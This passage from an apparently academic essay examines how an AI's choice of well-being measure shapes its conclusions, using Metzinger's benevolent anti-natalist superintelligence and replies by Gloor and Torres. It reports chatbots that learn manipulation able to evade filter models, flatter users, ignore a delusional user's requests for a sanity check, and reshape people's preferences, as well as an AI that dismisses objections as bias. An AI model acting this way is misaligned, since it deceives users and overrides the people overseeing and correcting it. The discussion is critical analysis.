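Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that knows more than people do about both facts and moral reasoning. It is sincerely benevolent and respects the values that people gave it, including the value of happiness. Its argument has four premises:

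1. The balance of life is negative. The AI finds that for nearly all living creatures, the bad in life outweighs the good. They don't notice, because evolution equipped them to deceive themselves.
2. Suffering is more urgent than joy. It comes with a pressing need for change and a feeling of losing control, so it is not simply happiness with a minus sign. The AI sees a trace of this in the common belief that helping someone who suffers matters more than making a happy person happier. It decides to minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness.
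3. Nobody suffers from not existing.
4. People who disagree are suffering from existence bias, the evolved drive to stay alive, so their disagreement does not count against the argument.

The AI concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. Metzinger notes that anti-natalists, who think it is bad to come into existence, generally oppose killing anyone. They want people to stop having children, so that humanity ends peacefully.

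The more priority the argument's second premise gives to suffering, the less the argument needs its first. If suffering merely counts for more than pleasure, it still matters how much of each a life contains. A life made up entirely of Day As has a positive balance until displeasure counts 7.5 times as much as pleasure. If suffering has absolute priority, no amount of pleasure can make up for the last hour of the day, and the AI could reject even that life without any evidence that most lives are bad. Metzinger leaves open which kind of priority the AI would adopt.

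The evidence for the first premise is weak. Metzinger's pilot studies with students don't show how many moments were bad, and most people do not regard their lives as worse than nothing. The third premise is true but supports less than it seems to, since nobody enjoys not existing either. If the balance of life really is negative, the premise only answers the objection that people would miss out. If lives are mixed, the AI also needs a principle such as the philosopher David Benatar's, that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad.

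The appeal to existence bias is the most troubling step. Metzinger may be right that people would call their lives good whether or not they were, which would make their reports poor evidence. But discounting those reports only reduces the AI's evidence that life is good. For evidence that life is bad, it would need something like accurate records of feeling with a defensible zero point. An AI that attributed every objection to bias also couldn't learn from people that it had made a mistake.

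Metzinger says the scenario is a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and assigns it no probability. He accepts that the first premise might be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might give human lives a positive balance, perhaps with the superintelligence's help. He calls this possibility "Scenario 2" and adds that wild animals would still suffer if it succeeded. He doesn't believe there are moral facts, so he thinks the AI would only have made people's own values consistent, not discovered a moral fact.

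Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, objects that this last step has no single correct result. There is no neutral instruction to "do ethics", so the AI's conclusion depends on how its designers explained the task. An AI told to infer values from people's choices would see them going to great lengths to stay alive, and could never conclude that they were biased. An AI told to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent would have to choose among many ways of resolving the conflicts within each person. Gloor finds existence bias a useful concept and gives great weight to reducing suffering, but thinks that an AI which considers only experience leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

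This seems right, and the measures of well-being support it. An AI would find the typical life barely better than nothing or comfortably good depending on where its designers put the neutral point, and a more intelligent AI would still not know which level they meant in their instructions.

Gloor also asks whether designers should rule out Metzinger's outcome in advance. If they do, the AI can never tell them that their attachment to life is a mistake, even if it is. If they don't, they may get a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects. One compromise is to accept such a conclusion only if the AI could persuade people of it by honest argument.

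*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) considers an AI that convinces everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the process of dying out is bad, so there would be nothing wrong with this if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. Further-loss views also count the missing future as a loss in itself, so even a voluntary extinction would be a tragedy. Supporters of extinction would think a world without people was better. All three groups could have the same information about how people feel and still judge the AI's actions differently.

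### Using several measures at once

A natural remedy is to combine several measures. If an AI ranks the three days by total utility, bad hours and peak-end score and adds up the ranks, Day C wins because it is never worse than second. The day of near-constant misery with a wonderful last minute would lose badly on two of the three measures. Combining measures thus rules out plans that do well on one measure by doing terribly on the others.

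The result still depends on which measures the AI combines and how it combines them. If it replaces the peak-end score with average feeling, which probably describes people's memories of whole days better, Day A comes out ahead instead. Han and colleagues trained their chatbots on a weighted mixture of hearts, helpfulness and safety. Raising the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the gain in hearts from about 10% to 28%, but also increased the loss in helpfulness from 4% to 16%. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful. A pointless goodbye, which can earn enough hearts in a weighted sum to make up for being useless, would then earn nothing.

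Combining measures doesn't correct an error they all share. Feelings, memories and life satisfaction are all reported by the same person, so an AI that made users eager to please it could raise all three. Adding an outside check helps only to a limited extent. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, mixing in standard safety training hardly reduced the chatbots' harmful behaviour, though it improved their scores on safety tests. Using other AI models to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation that those models missed.

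### Staying uncertain about the measure

Designers could have the AI treat the right measure as uncertain instead of giving it a fixed formula. The AI would assign each candidate measure a probability and choose the plan with the highest expected score. Because the measures use different units, the table rescales each one so that the worst of the three days scores 0 and the best scores 1.

| | Day A | Day B | Day C |
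|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Time feeling bad | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| Peak-end score | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Expected score with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Expected score with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A modest change in the probabilities moves the choice from Day A to Day C. This is useful because it shows that the decision is close and that the AI should ask the person. An AI that was certain of its measure would have no reason to ask. Uncertainty also makes Metzinger's conclusion harder to reach, since the AI would have to consider that happiness, or people's own goals, might outweigh suffering.

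But someone has to choose the common scale, and that choice can change which day the AI picks. Suppose the AI adds a fourth option, 16 hours at −10, which is the worst day on every measure. Stretching the scales to include it changes the expected scores under the first set of probabilities to 0.85 for Day A and 0.90 for Day C. The AI would switch from A to C because of a day it would never choose. Being uncertain between measures also can't help if the right one is missing from the list, and a powerful optimiser would still search for plans that exploit the mixture.

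Gloor takes a similar approach to disagreement between people. He would have AI developers look for a compromise that people with different values each find close to ideal, and protect it against failures that would leave the world worse than if nobody had tried. Universal anti-natalism would probably fail for lack of support, while Scenario 2 might pass. This gives minorities some protection, but somebody still has to decide whose values to include and how much weight to give them.

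### Avoiding what people cannot undo

Whatever its measure, an AI could refuse to do anything that people cannot reverse. Nozick's 1974 experience machine returns people to reality every two years to reconsider, while his 1989 version keeps them for life. If an AI put people in the machine because its measure was wrong, they would lose two years in the first version and the rest of their lives in the second. This rule would also block the quickest routes to an empty world and give developers time to correct the measure.

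If most people stay in whatever situation they are in, as De Brigard's results suggest, very few may leave even when offered an exit every two years. The AI could make this worse by changing what people want while they are inside, so that their decision to stay would rest on preferences it had helped to shape.

Many harms also build up from steps that look harmless. Anderson and colleagues warn that small nudges can gradually change people's beliefs and habits without any single reply being seriously wrong. In Torres's example of voluntary extinction, couples could change their minds for years, and the loss becomes permanent only when nobody young enough to have children is left. To prevent such harms, an AI would have to track the combined effect of its actions over decades, which is much harder than checking each action.

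Inaction can also have permanent effects. A patient who doesn't get a transplant in time dies, and a child who misses several years of school may never catch up. A strict ban on permanent effects would prevent an AI from helping either of them, so any workable rule has to weigh the permanent effects of acting against those of waiting.

### Asking for consent

Requiring consent stops an AI from imposing its measure on people who would refuse. Someone who wants Day A could have it even if the AI's formula favours Day C. Consent would rule out the drug that lets a patient suffer and forget, since nearly all patients who understood the offer would choose the anaesthetic. In the opt-in mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, the AI would also have to explain briefly why it disagrees with the user.

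Consent only works if the AI does what people agreed to. The at-fault posters in Zhang and colleagues' experiment asked for honesty and got almost as much extra approval as everyone else. Anderson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a user, who was becoming delusional over days of continuous conversation, repeatedly asked the assistant for a sanity check. The assistant treated the requests as part of the story and carried on. A setting labelled "be honest with me" won't protect users if training rewards something else, so developers would need to test whether such requests change the system's behaviour.

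An optimiser can also influence consent. It could describe only the last hour of Day B, or lower the woman's hopes before asking whether she is content with her life. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI whose rewards match a person's true utility can change their preferences through its recommendations and gradually reduce their control over later choices. Consent would be more trustworthy if someone who gains nothing from the answer asked for it before the influence began, but this would not show how to treat a person who objects beforehand and is sincerely grateful afterwards.

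Consent also cannot settle decisions about people who do not exist yet. Metzinger's AI acts on behalf of future beings, who cannot agree to be born or object to not being born. Existing people can refuse the plan, and he expects that they would declare war on the AI. But they have their own reasons for wanting descendants, so their refusal does not show whether those descendants would be glad to exist.
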